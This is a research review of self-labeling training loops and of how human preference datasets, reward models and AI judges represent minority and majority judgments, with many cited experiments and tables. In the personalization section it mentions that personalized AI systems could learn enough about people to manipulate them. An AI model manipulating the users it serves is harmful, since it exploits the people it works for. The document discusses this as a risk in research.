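In the loops above, nobody judged the text before the next model learned from it, except in the filtering experiment. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, which judge their own responses without human judges in the loop. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them according to written instructions, and trains with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. The updated model then writes and judges the next batch.

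A model retrained on its own output can express a preference in two ways. It can act as a judge of responses, or researchers can calculate its preference from how much training has changed the probability of each response, as in the DPO formula. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods in a version of Mistral-7B over three rounds. The methods gave different preferences on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

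The current judge and the DPO preference also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs from the previous round. Training had already fitted the DPO preference to the previous judge's labels for those pairs, so most of this disagreement is between the current judge and the previous one. If the developer relabeled the old pairs, nearly half of the winners might change. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the new judge may be better than the old one, or that judging never improved. The second explanation seems more likely here, since this model's judgments were right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench.

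The responses drifted in one direction even though the labels here, unlike those in the loop that Fu and colleagues analyzed, didn't settle on the previous round's favorites. With a stronger starting model, average length grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters in three rounds. The plain win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%. A loop with unstable labels can still steadily favor one style if the errors lean slightly the same way.

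Zhou and colleagues' remedy trains the model to make its two preference signals agree, and uses only the pairs on which they do. For the weaker starting model, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. However, when one signal gives an answer a probability above 70%, the method pushes the other toward the same answer and toward certainty. A correct estimate that people split 75 to 25 would therefore move toward unanimity, which could be bad for the minority.

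*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a more cautious labeling rule for a model that judges its own moral arguments. The model compares every pair in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. This keeps noise from presentation order out of the labels. But it shows only whether the model is undecided, and a model can be consistent on a question that divides people.

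### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Parameters | Rounds | Each round starts from | Human text in later rounds | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Up to 20 or more | Original or previous model | At most prompts | AI judge's score for a trait |
| Vo and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Original model | None | Mentions of owls |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 5 | Original or previous model | Openings or examples | Accuracy gap between men and women |
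| *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* | 7 billion | 10 | Original model | At most prompts | Variety and regularity of sentences |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | Previous model | Prompts | Win rates and agreement of rewards |

The most important difference may be whether the original model already had the tendency. It had no particular preference for owls or lucky charms, so each restart pulled the chain back toward a model without the trait. Gender stereotypes and common sentence patterns were already in the original model, so restarting can't remove them. If so, a loop with restarts would weaken a minority preference that the original model lacks and keep one it already has. But this doesn't explain everything, because restarts didn't return the gender gap to its original level. The gap was 10.3 points before any training on biographies and about 18 after five rounds with restarts.

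Fresh human text doesn't explain the difference, because Proskurina and colleagues used more of it than anyone else in the table and their gaps still widened. Their human text covered only the openings of the biographies, and the model could fill in stereotyped details in the rest. Model size could matter, since nobody in this group measured gender gaps in a larger model, but Roe and colleagues mostly saw traits fade in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

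The measures also differ in sensitivity. Roe and colleagues called a trait amplified only if it rose by at least 15 points on average across 12 questions. A change confined to one kind of question, like the change that affected male nurses, could be large for the people concerned and still fall below that threshold.

### From a planted trait to divided opinion

In the experiments with planted traits, every seed example showed the trait. A minority judgment appears in only some of the seed examples, and the others favor a different judgment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied that share in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, though without a self-labeling loop. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the US gave different answers, and built training sets in which the Democratic answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. They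 did the same for groups that differed in education or religion.

After training, the models favored the larger side by more than its share of the data. This held for all three models and all five combinations of training methods, and also when Liu and colleagues compared full probabilities instead of only the top answer. Having the models reason before answering mostly removed this excess.

Liu and colleagues then retrained eleven models that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Supervised training on a roughly even mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought every model back to neutral. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Continual preference training can therefore preserve an early imbalance even when later data are balanced.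 In a self-labeling loop, the later data would be unbalanced because a model that already leans to one side would label them.

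## Measurements of whose judgments human datasets and AI labelers contain

An AI labeler's preferences come from the people who judged the seed comparisons and from what the model learned before training on those judgments. Researchers have measured both, mostly outside self-labeling loops, so their results describe the preferences a loop starts with and those the labeler is likely to add.

### How few people make a dataset

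Anthropic's public preference dataset, which several of the experiments above used, contains 169,352 comparisons, most of them from 28 people. Even if those 28 made only half of the comparisons, they averaged about 3,000 each, so one person with unusual tastes could account for almost 2% of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show how two newer datasets differ.

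| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

If one person in a hundred holds an opinion, a random sample of 28 people would miss it 75% of the time, a sample of 115 would miss it 31% of the time, and a sample of 3,603 almost never would.

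Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment to capture more variety. They hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and for each country they made a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators chose among four responses to each prompt, whether preset or their own, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Some prompts have ten or more annotators, so researchers can see how opinion splits on the same responses. They cannot do this with PRISM's 1,500 participants, because no two of them judged the same conversation.

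Outsiders usually know less about the data behind commercial models. A 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, cited in Xu and colleagues' position paper on annotator disagreement, found that the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022.

### Responses that annotators never see

Even a varied group of annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown. To test how much choice annotators usually get, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. Two responses reflected opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the language model Llama-3.3-70B's default answer. Most prompts contrasted secular with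 traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Someone who wants a traditional answer usually can't pick one, so their choice reflects a less important difference, such as length or tone.

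In one training experiment, GPT-4o played an annotator who always favored one value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The trained models hardly moved toward that value, even when the responses it chose between came from 21 different models. When a single model was instead told to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the trained models beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. The simulated annotator was equally consistent in both cases, so the difference must come from the responses. A seed set could therefore include thousands of labels from a minority and still teach a labeler almost nothing about what that minority wants.

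For the opening prompts in Community Alignment, one model wrote three deliberately different responses, and the fourth was a default answer. In tests, this method raised the share of response sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a security-minded answer to 53%. These are large improvements, but people with those values would still often find no suitable response.

### Majority votes and unanimous labels

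When several people judge the same comparison, developers often keep only one answer. If 30% of people prefer option B, it wins 21.6% of votes among three randomly chosen people and 16.3% of votes among five. A stricter rule, which keeps a comparison only if all three people agree, discards 63% of comparisons and leaves B with 7.3% of the remaining labels. The minority therefore loses about three quarters of its share before a model labels anything. Taking each label from one randomly chosen person would preserve the 30% share on average.

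Some developers filter annotations for agreement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports keeping only high-agreement annotations about when a character should generate an image. For ordinary chat responses, the researchers tested whether such a filter improves a reward model. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and the researchers trained on only the unanimous pairs, on all three labels for every pair, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one type of reward model.

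| Training labels | Test pairs with unanimous labels | Test pairs with one random label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 59.0 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9 | 59.0 |
| All labels | 70.6 | 58.9 |
| One random label per pair | 71.0 | 60.2 |

A second type of reward model gave similar results. Keeping the disputed labels barely reduced accuracy where people agreed, so a developer gains little by removing them. However, the unanimous set reached the same accuracy with fewer pairs, which may matter to a developer who pays per training example.

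Neither test shows what happened to minority judgments. The first contains no disputed pairs. The second does, but it measures only accuracy, which can stay high even when minority judgments are lost.

A majority rule can also discard answers that most people accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Two answers are reasonable: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A dataset that keeps only the most popular answer would treat the other as the worse answer.

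In one experiment, 20 Malaysians judged AI-written responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people marked each prompt's three responses as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two people, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response with majority support. One of the three response positions was the top choice on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

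Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded answers reflect different cultural and practical viewpoints, and the participants' written reasons support this in some cases. The 79% figure doesn't support it. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure mainly shows that most of the responses were good enough for most people. It also leaves out minority judgments, because a response that only one of the three people accepted doesn't count as a loss.

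### Reward models, AI judges and demographic groups

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to measure the leanings of seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the models tended to favor the same groups. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, with the closest agreement on income (0.91) and almost none on citizenship (0.05). The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. If other reward models share these leanings, a developer can't cancel out one labeler's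 bias just by adding a second.

However, similar rankings don't prove that the reward models favor similar opinions. A model that gives all answers nearly equal scores will also give them nearly equal probabilities, so it will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) examined this kind of distortion in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They had 23 open language models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales, and compared the results with ratings from 971 annotators who had reported their gender, age, race and education. A model's match with a demographic group is scored as 1 minus a quarter of the average distance, in rating steps, that the model's probabilities would have to move to reproduce the group's ratings.

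The models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.089 on average for base models (those without instruction training) and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The second figure is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step. Across the three tasks, the models also matched college-educated annotators best, which is the opposite of Elle's finding on education. The two studies used different kinds of models and questions, so neither result shows which groups AI labelers match best in general.

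The number of annotators alone can create such a gap. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people would rate a comment 2 and half would rate it 3, and the model predicts exactly that. If many annotators from the first group rate the comment, the model gets a perfect score of 1. If only one annotator from the second group rates it, the only rating is a 2 or a 3, so half of the model's probability is one step off. Its score for that group drops to 0.875, which is 0.125 lower than for the first group even though the two groups have identical opinions.

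Occhipinti and colleagues removed this effect by keeping one random rating per group for each text. The gaps for base models shrank substantially and a few reversed, so annotator counts explained most of them. The race gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but they stayed in the same direction in every model. This is good evidence of a real difference in the models that developers are more likely to use as labelers, though its size is uncertain. The difference also varied by task. On offensiveness, the uncorrected gap was only 0.023, and three of the twelve instruction-tuned models didn't match White annotators better than Black ones.

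Telling a model whose judgment to imitate can make this worse. For instruction-tuned models, a prompt describing a Black annotator lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. A prompt describing a woman raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were only 0.003 above average. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype about who takes offense. Pseudo-labels made this way would exaggerate how offensive Black annotators find the comments and show a difference for women that barely exists in the human ratings.

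Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied four small models using four datasets on harmful content. They collected the cases where a model chose a rating that no human annotator had given, and summarized how unusual the model's ratings were in those cases. They made similar summaries for the annotators in one of the datasets and found the quarter of them closest to each model. Without any bias, about 25% of each demographic group should be in that quarter.

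With model summaries from the other three datasets, 21 to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the closest quarter, compared with 28 to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African men were the largest of the ten groups, with 169 annotators, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group may not bring models closer to it. But these models hadn't been trained on the annotations, so the experiment can't show whether training on more of them would help.

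The pattern also did not hold when the model and the annotators had rated the same texts. In that case, 27% of the young African men were in the quarter of annotators closest to one model, but only 13% were in the quarter closest to another. With the other datasets, the figures were nearly identical for all four models, which suggests that the ranking may depend more on how the annotators use the rating scale than on the models.

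The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose ratings that no human had given. In self-labeling, a confidence threshold would therefore tend to keep labels that represent nobody in the dataset.

### Experts, crowdworkers and AI judges

Annotators differ in training as well as background. In the dataset MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts gave different labels, counting ties, on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. An AI labeler trained on the crowdworkers' hard labels could therefore start with the opposite answer on that 9.2% from one trained on the experts' labels.

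The 9.2% doesn't necessarily mean that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose two experts and two crowdworkers each independently pick A 80% of the time. When the experts agree with each other and so do the crowdworkers, the two pairs will still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Comparing two pairs of crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2% is due to chance.

Jha also had three open models judge 2,500 of the comparisons twice, once with the responses in each order. When a model gave the same answer both times, it agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. Over all the sampled comparisons, the differences were 4.3 points or less, and two were not clearly different from zero. So these models probably lean slightly toward the crowdworkers' judgments. They may have learned this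 from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but Jha had no records of their training data to check.

The judges' inconsistency was a bigger problem. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the winner in 24% to 45% of comparisons. In another test, changing only the format of the answer made one model contradict itself more than half the time. A developer using such a model to label data could therefore change more pseudo-labels by editing the prompt than by hiring different annotators.

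Average results can hide differences between annotators. When Jha ranked six language models by win rate, expert and crowd labels produced the same order. But Jha estimates that switching between expert and crowd labels would move at least one model in 86% of rankings with ten models. Even a stable ranking would provide little reassurance here, because a labeler learns from individual comparisons.

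### How a pooled label hides disagreement

Researchers usually test an AI judge against a single pooled label, such as the majority vote or the median rating. For example, ten people might judge every comparison, with two of them from a community that always disagrees with the other eight. A judge that always gives the eight people's answer scores 100% against the majority label, although it never agrees with the other two.

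*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses people's ratings of software documentation to show how much a single agreement score can hide. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 short messages described changes to a program. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.87 on messages that all six people rated the same, but only 0.15 on the 45% of messages where their ratings differed by two points or more.

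Pooling people's ratings can also make an AI judge look better than the people. The same six people rated how well the messages explained the reasons for the changes. On the disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median of their ratings was 0.63, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.40. This comparison favors GPT-4 because a median is less erratic than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was too small to be reliable.

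Selecting items on which certain raters disagree also distorts comparisons, because it makes those raters look inconsistent and anyone who wasn't part of the selection look better. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43. When a person took the model's place as judge and the remaining raters determined which summaries were disputed, that person appeared to win by similar amounts, 0.48 and 0.39 for two programming languages.

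These datasets don't identify groups of raters, so they can't show whether the same people were repeatedly outvoted. The method would still help with preference data, because a developer could report a labeler's agreement separately for comparisons with different levels of human disagreement, next to the score of a person left out of the vote. To find a neglected community, the developer would need held-out labels from its members.

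### Whether people would make the same choice again

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement all these measurements treat as worth preserving may not come from stable preferences. In a 2026 retest, people repeated their earlier choice only 68% of the time. If the other choices changed because of mood, fatigue or indifference, a loop that dilutes the less common answer may not erase anyone's stable preference.

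But two very different populations could produce that 68%, assuming that each choice has two options:

- **Everyone is slightly unsure.** All people favor the same answer and pick it 80% of the time.
- **Some people are certain.** Thirty-six percent have firm views and never change their answer, and the other 64% choose at random.

In the first population, nobody consistently wants the less common answer. In the second, if people with firm views split evenly, 18% of people always want A and 18% always want B.

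Saravanan and colleagues measure the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. This gap distinguishes the two populations. In the first, both rates are 32%, so the gap is zero. In the second, people still change their answers 32% of the time, but two people disagree 50% of the time, so the gap is 18 points. Two people can't disagree more than 50% of the time on average in this setting, so with a repeat rate of 68%, stable differences account for at most 18 of those 50 points, or 36% of the disagreement. The objection is therefore partly right, but we can't tell from the retest figure alone whether the stable share is 36% or zero.

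This makes some of the earlier results look weaker. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each person saw about 14 prompts on the two main value dimensions, or roughly seven on each if they were equally common. People who chose at random among the three value-based responses would typically score 15 points above or below the middle of a 100-point scale. Chance could explain part of the variety in people's scores and part of their mismatch with the 21 models. Splitting each person's answers in half and comparing the two scores would show how much of the variety is stable. The scarcity of traditional responses is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

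Indifference probably explains some of the instability too. In the experiment by Chua and colleagues, people accepted more than one response 70% of the time. A person who has to choose between two acceptable responses may well choose differently next week. Asking people whether each response is acceptable, as well as which is better, would help separate indifference from a real preference.

Other evidence suggests that some disagreement persists. Black annotators gave higher offensiveness ratings on average across many judgments, and averaging should largely cancel out random individual choices. However, only 251 people rated those comments, so the difference may partly reflect who happened to take part.

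To settle the matter, researchers would need several people to judge the same comparisons at least twice, with a code identifying each person. The second session should come late enough that people don't remember their answers, since memory would make preferences look more stable than they are. Swapping the order of the responses would show how many choices depend on position. With 1,000 independent repeats, researchers could estimate a dataset's average repeat rate to within about 3 percentage points. Community Alignment already has prompts with ten or more annotators, so having the same annotators judge them again would supply the missing data on how often people repeat their own choices.

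One repeat isn't enough to classify an individual, because someone who chooses at random gives the same answer twice half the time. Even five identical answers would happen by chance 6% of the time. Asking each person many questions of the same kind would be more practical. Someone who picks the short answer for soup, bread and roast chicken probably does prefer brief cooking advice, even if they change their mind about one of the recipes.

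## Trials of methods meant to keep minority preferences

A developer who knows whose preferences a labeler predicts badly can spend part of the labeling budget asking those people directly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested this in a setup much like one round of self-labeling. A model assigns soft labels to most of a large set of comparisons, people's own answers replace a fifth of those labels, and the developer trains the model on the mixture. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), chooses which labels to replace.

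### Choosing whom to ask

Each comparison belongs to one person, whom a written profile describes. The model reads the profile and estimates the probability, p, that this person prefers the first response. WAPA measures how well the training data represent a person by that person's utility:

U = 1 − (1/M) × Σ (p − y)²

M is the number of comparisons for the person, and y is 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 if they don't. The sum covers only the comparisons that still lack a human label. A prediction of 50% adds 0.25, and a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence adds 0.81.

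The developer then tries to maximize the total welfare of everyone in the data:

J = Σ w × (U + ε)^ρ / ρ

The weight w lets the developer favor a chosen group, for example by counting its members double. The parameter ρ sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to people with low utility, whom the data represent badly. At ρ = 1, a gain counts the same whoever receives it, and lowering ρ makes gains for those people count more. A larger constant ε (0.5 in the main tests) reduces this difference.

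The answer y is unknown until someone asks for it, so three larger models also predict it. WAPA uses the average of their predictions, q, as its best guess of y and estimates the error as q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The developer buys the label with the largest estimated gain in J, updates that person's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues proved that no other set of the same number of labels gives a higher estimated total.

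Suppose Ana has a utility of 0.90 and Ben has 0.75. Ana's most useful label would raise her utility by 0.06, and Ben's would raise his by 0.04. With ρ at 1, the developer asks Ana. With ρ at −5, a small gain for Ben counts about twice as much as the same gain for Ana, so the developer asks him. If Ana belongs to a favored group with double weight, the choice switches back to her.

### How much the worst-predicted people gained

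The main tests used four collections of 67 to 77 synthetic personas, with more than 600 comparisons each. Average utility was about 81 to 82% with no human labels. The table shows how many percentage points the worst-predicted tenth of personas fell below that average, with no human labels and with human labels for 20% of comparisons.

| How the developer chose the labels | Africa | Asia | North America | Europe |
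|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| At random | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Where the model was least certain | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| WAPA, with equal weights and ρ at 1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

A common way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask people about the comparisons where the model is least certain. Here it raised the average by about 1.2 points more than random choice did, but it helped the worst-predicted tenth by at most 0.6 points more, and in Europe not at all. A model is often confident when it gets someone's preferences wrong. The comparisons where this happens contain the largest errors, but they never reach the top of a list sorted by uncertainty.

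WAPA raised the utility of the worst-predicted tenth by 4.8 to 5.7 points more than random choice did. Little of this came from the formula's fairness weighting, since the table's last row weights everyone's gains equally, and lowering ρ to −5 added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Most of the benefit came from the larger models, which helped find the small model's confident mistakes.

Ding and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on each mixture. With ρ at −5 and double weight for a chosen group, WAPA recovered 75 to 86% of the average gap between training on pseudo-labels alone and training on all the true labels. Choosing the least certain comparisons recovered 40 to 49%. The average gap was less than 2 points of utility. For the worst-predicted tenth, the gap was 1.8 to 3.7 points, and WAPA recovered between 72% and slightly over 100% of it. The welfare settings made little difference after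 training. In the two collections where they compared four settings, no measure differed by more than 0.13 points.

### From synthetic personas to real people

The personas in these collections are synthetic, and a model also supplied their "true" preferences. The trial simulated human labeling by revealing answers already in the dataset. It had only one round of labeling, so it doesn't show what happens when the retrained model labels the next batch. Thirteen people did rank responses from the trained models, and on average placed WAPA's about level with those from full labeling. But they judged 96 selected cases by how well each response suited a described persona rather than by their own tastes.

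A second test used survey answers from 3,130 real people in the US, but it covered only the choice of labels, not training. The tenth of people whose answers were predicted worst scored 18 to 20 points below the average at the start, and 17 to 21 points below after WAPA had chosen 20% of the labels. Part of that gap is due to chance, because each person answered only 30 questions. If scores on a single question typically vary by 30 points, chance alone would put the lowest tenth about 10 points below the average. By the same calculation, chance could explain about 2 points of the gap between synthetic personas.

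WAPA also depends on the larger models disagreeing with the small one when it is wrong. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of preferring A, but the small model and all three larger ones predict 90%. The expected error is 0.73, but WAPA estimates it at 0.09, so the developer would probably never ask that person. This could easily happen to a small community, since reward models tend to favor the same demographic groups.

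An earlier routing method, *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025), assigns each comparison to a person or an AI labeler. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. Optimizing overall performance gives little protection to a small group. If AI labels reduce accuracy by 20 points for a group that supplies 2% of the comparisons, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, and the developer could gain more by sending other comparisons to people.

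### Making a group's labels consistent

A developer may need fewer human labels if a model has already learned from its pretraining text what a group thinks. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to extract that knowledge as follows:

1. Take a set of claims about a group, such as that most people in Brazil would give a certain answer to a survey question, and label each one true or false at random.
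2. Score the whole set by how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others.
3. Change labels one at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and, early in the search, some that lower it.
4. Put the finished examples into a chat model's prompt and ask it new questions about the group.

The main version of the method uses no human labels and doesn't retrain a model. On questions about 13 countries, the chat model was right 71.7% of the time with the method's examples, 71.2% with the groups' real answers as examples, and 63.9% with no examples. On questions about US political groups, the figures were 81.9%, 81.0% and 69.5%, respectively.

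The consistency of labels seems to matter more than their accuracy. Mahbub and colleagues made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had random errors, and it did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. A plausible reason is that consistent labels describe a recognizable kind of person, even if some are wrong.

That would also explain which groups gained least. Accuracy rose significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose opinions follow no single pattern. It rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. In a separate test of response styles, accuracy rose from 67% to 74% for users who want direct, concise answers and from 85% to 97% for users who want an empathetic coach.

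Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels for each of the three countries with the worst results. They ran the search on four parts of the data, and each time fixed the true answer to the question on which the labels were least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the same number of labels went to randomly chosen questions.

The results depended strongly on the first judgments, because one human label in each search made a difference of 28 points. But all these runs used the same random starting point, so some of the difference may come from the search itself. Choosing the three weakest countries also makes some improvement likely by chance.

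The test also counts only each group's most common answer as correct. If 55% of people in a country choose one answer, the method is meant to label that answer true and the other false. It can therefore preserve a difference between countries while losing the views of the other 45% within one of them. Soft labels could record that split, but the search labels each claim either true or false.

### A reward model for each group

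Class-rebalancing methods can't restore a minority answer that hard labels never produce. A separate reward model for each group can, because the answer may be the majority view within its own group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first trained a single reward model on the combined choices of two groups of users with opposing tastes, both played by GPT-4. The table gives that model's accuracy in percent, and the last column weights the two groups by size.

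| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

The minority's accuracy fell by 28 points, but a developer who looked only at the last column would see almost the same score in the first and last rows.

MaxMin-RLHF begins with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that gives their choices the highest probability. It retrains each model on the users assigned to it, reassigns everyone, and repeats. With 60 simulated users in two equal groups, this procedure sorted everyone correctly after four passes. The method then trains a single language model, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

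In three tests with two groups each, this model's win rate was 0.8 to 8 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with a single reward model on an even mixture. All six groups did better, but each test had only 50 prompts, so no single result is reliable.

Identifying the group with the lowest reward is also difficult. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so raising every reward in one group's model by the same amount wouldn't change its predictions, but could change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, which the data can't determine.

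Separate models also leave small groups with little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only when the minority made up at least 20% of the data. Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's choices, then learns how much weight each group gives them, so a small group's few labels have to determine only its weights. This raised the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%.

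Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, ran a simulation with 60 raters and 971 comparisons. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones, and twenty technical ones. The researchers separated these groups with an automatic method that sorted the choices into three clusters, each with its own reward model.

| Cluster | One reward model | Separate reward models |
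|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| Second | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Third | 40.3 | 73.1 |
| All raters | 46.9 | 67.9 |

The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. With roughly 80 test comparisons per cluster, each accuracy could be off by about 10 points, so the narrower gap may be due to chance. The gains in the first and third clusters are too large to be explained that way, but the single model did worse than guessing, so it is a weak baseline. Gopinadh and colleagues call the second cluster the majority, but they created three groups of equal size, so the simulation provides little evidence about small minorities.

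### One model for each person

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for going further and learning each individual's preferences, partly because most people are in a minority about something. If opinion splits 60 to 40 on three unrelated matters, such as length, formality and technical detail, only 22% of people side with the majority on all three. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30% from personalization on one benchmark, and notes that small add-ons to a shared model make it affordable to serve thousands of users.

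A single reward model doesn't always favor the majority's first choice, though. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule, which a standard reward model approximates, tends to favor broadly acceptable compromises over answers that divide people. Suppose 55% of people rank four answers in the order thorough, medium, rambling, brief, and the other 45% rank them brief, medium, rambling, thorough. The medium answer comes first because it wins 67% of its comparisons with the others, while the thorough answer wins 55%. If the developer reduces every comparison to its majority label, the thorough answer comes first instead.

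A compromise may suit people who must share one answer, such as a public notice, but it's less attractive when two people talk to a chatbot separately and each could get answers of the length they want.

Personalization is also path dependent. If someone's first few choices happen to favor short answers, a personalized labeler could extend that preference to everything they read. Gârbacea warns that such systems may lock people into their current values, confirm their existing beliefs, or learn enough about them to manipulate them. She proposes safeguards such as letting people see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and deliberately showing them a range of views. She also replies that serving everyone according to majority norms is a form of manipulation. That reply is weaker, because a common standard is at least the same for everyone and easier for outsiders to inspect.

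### When group membership is unknown or private

Most of these methods need a record of which judgments come from the same person or group. Many datasets don't include this, and people may have good reasons to keep it private. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences, so removing those details from a profile may not keep them private.

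A developer can still look for a stable minority without knowing who people are, as long as it can tell which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pairs of choices by the same person, even on different questions, supply the information that unlinked comparisons lack. Suppose 30% of people choose the brief answer on each of two cooking questions. If a stable minority wants brevity, up to 30% will choose it both times. If everyone has the same mild preference for longer answers and chooses independently each time, only 9% will.

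Letting annotators abstain also helps. Saravanan and colleagues show that abstentions reveal how many people have no preference, which repeated choices alone do not. A developer could therefore link each person's answers with a random code, offer a "no preference" option, and never ask about ethnicity or religion. Even a random code carries some risk in a very small community, where a few answers about burial customs might identify someone.

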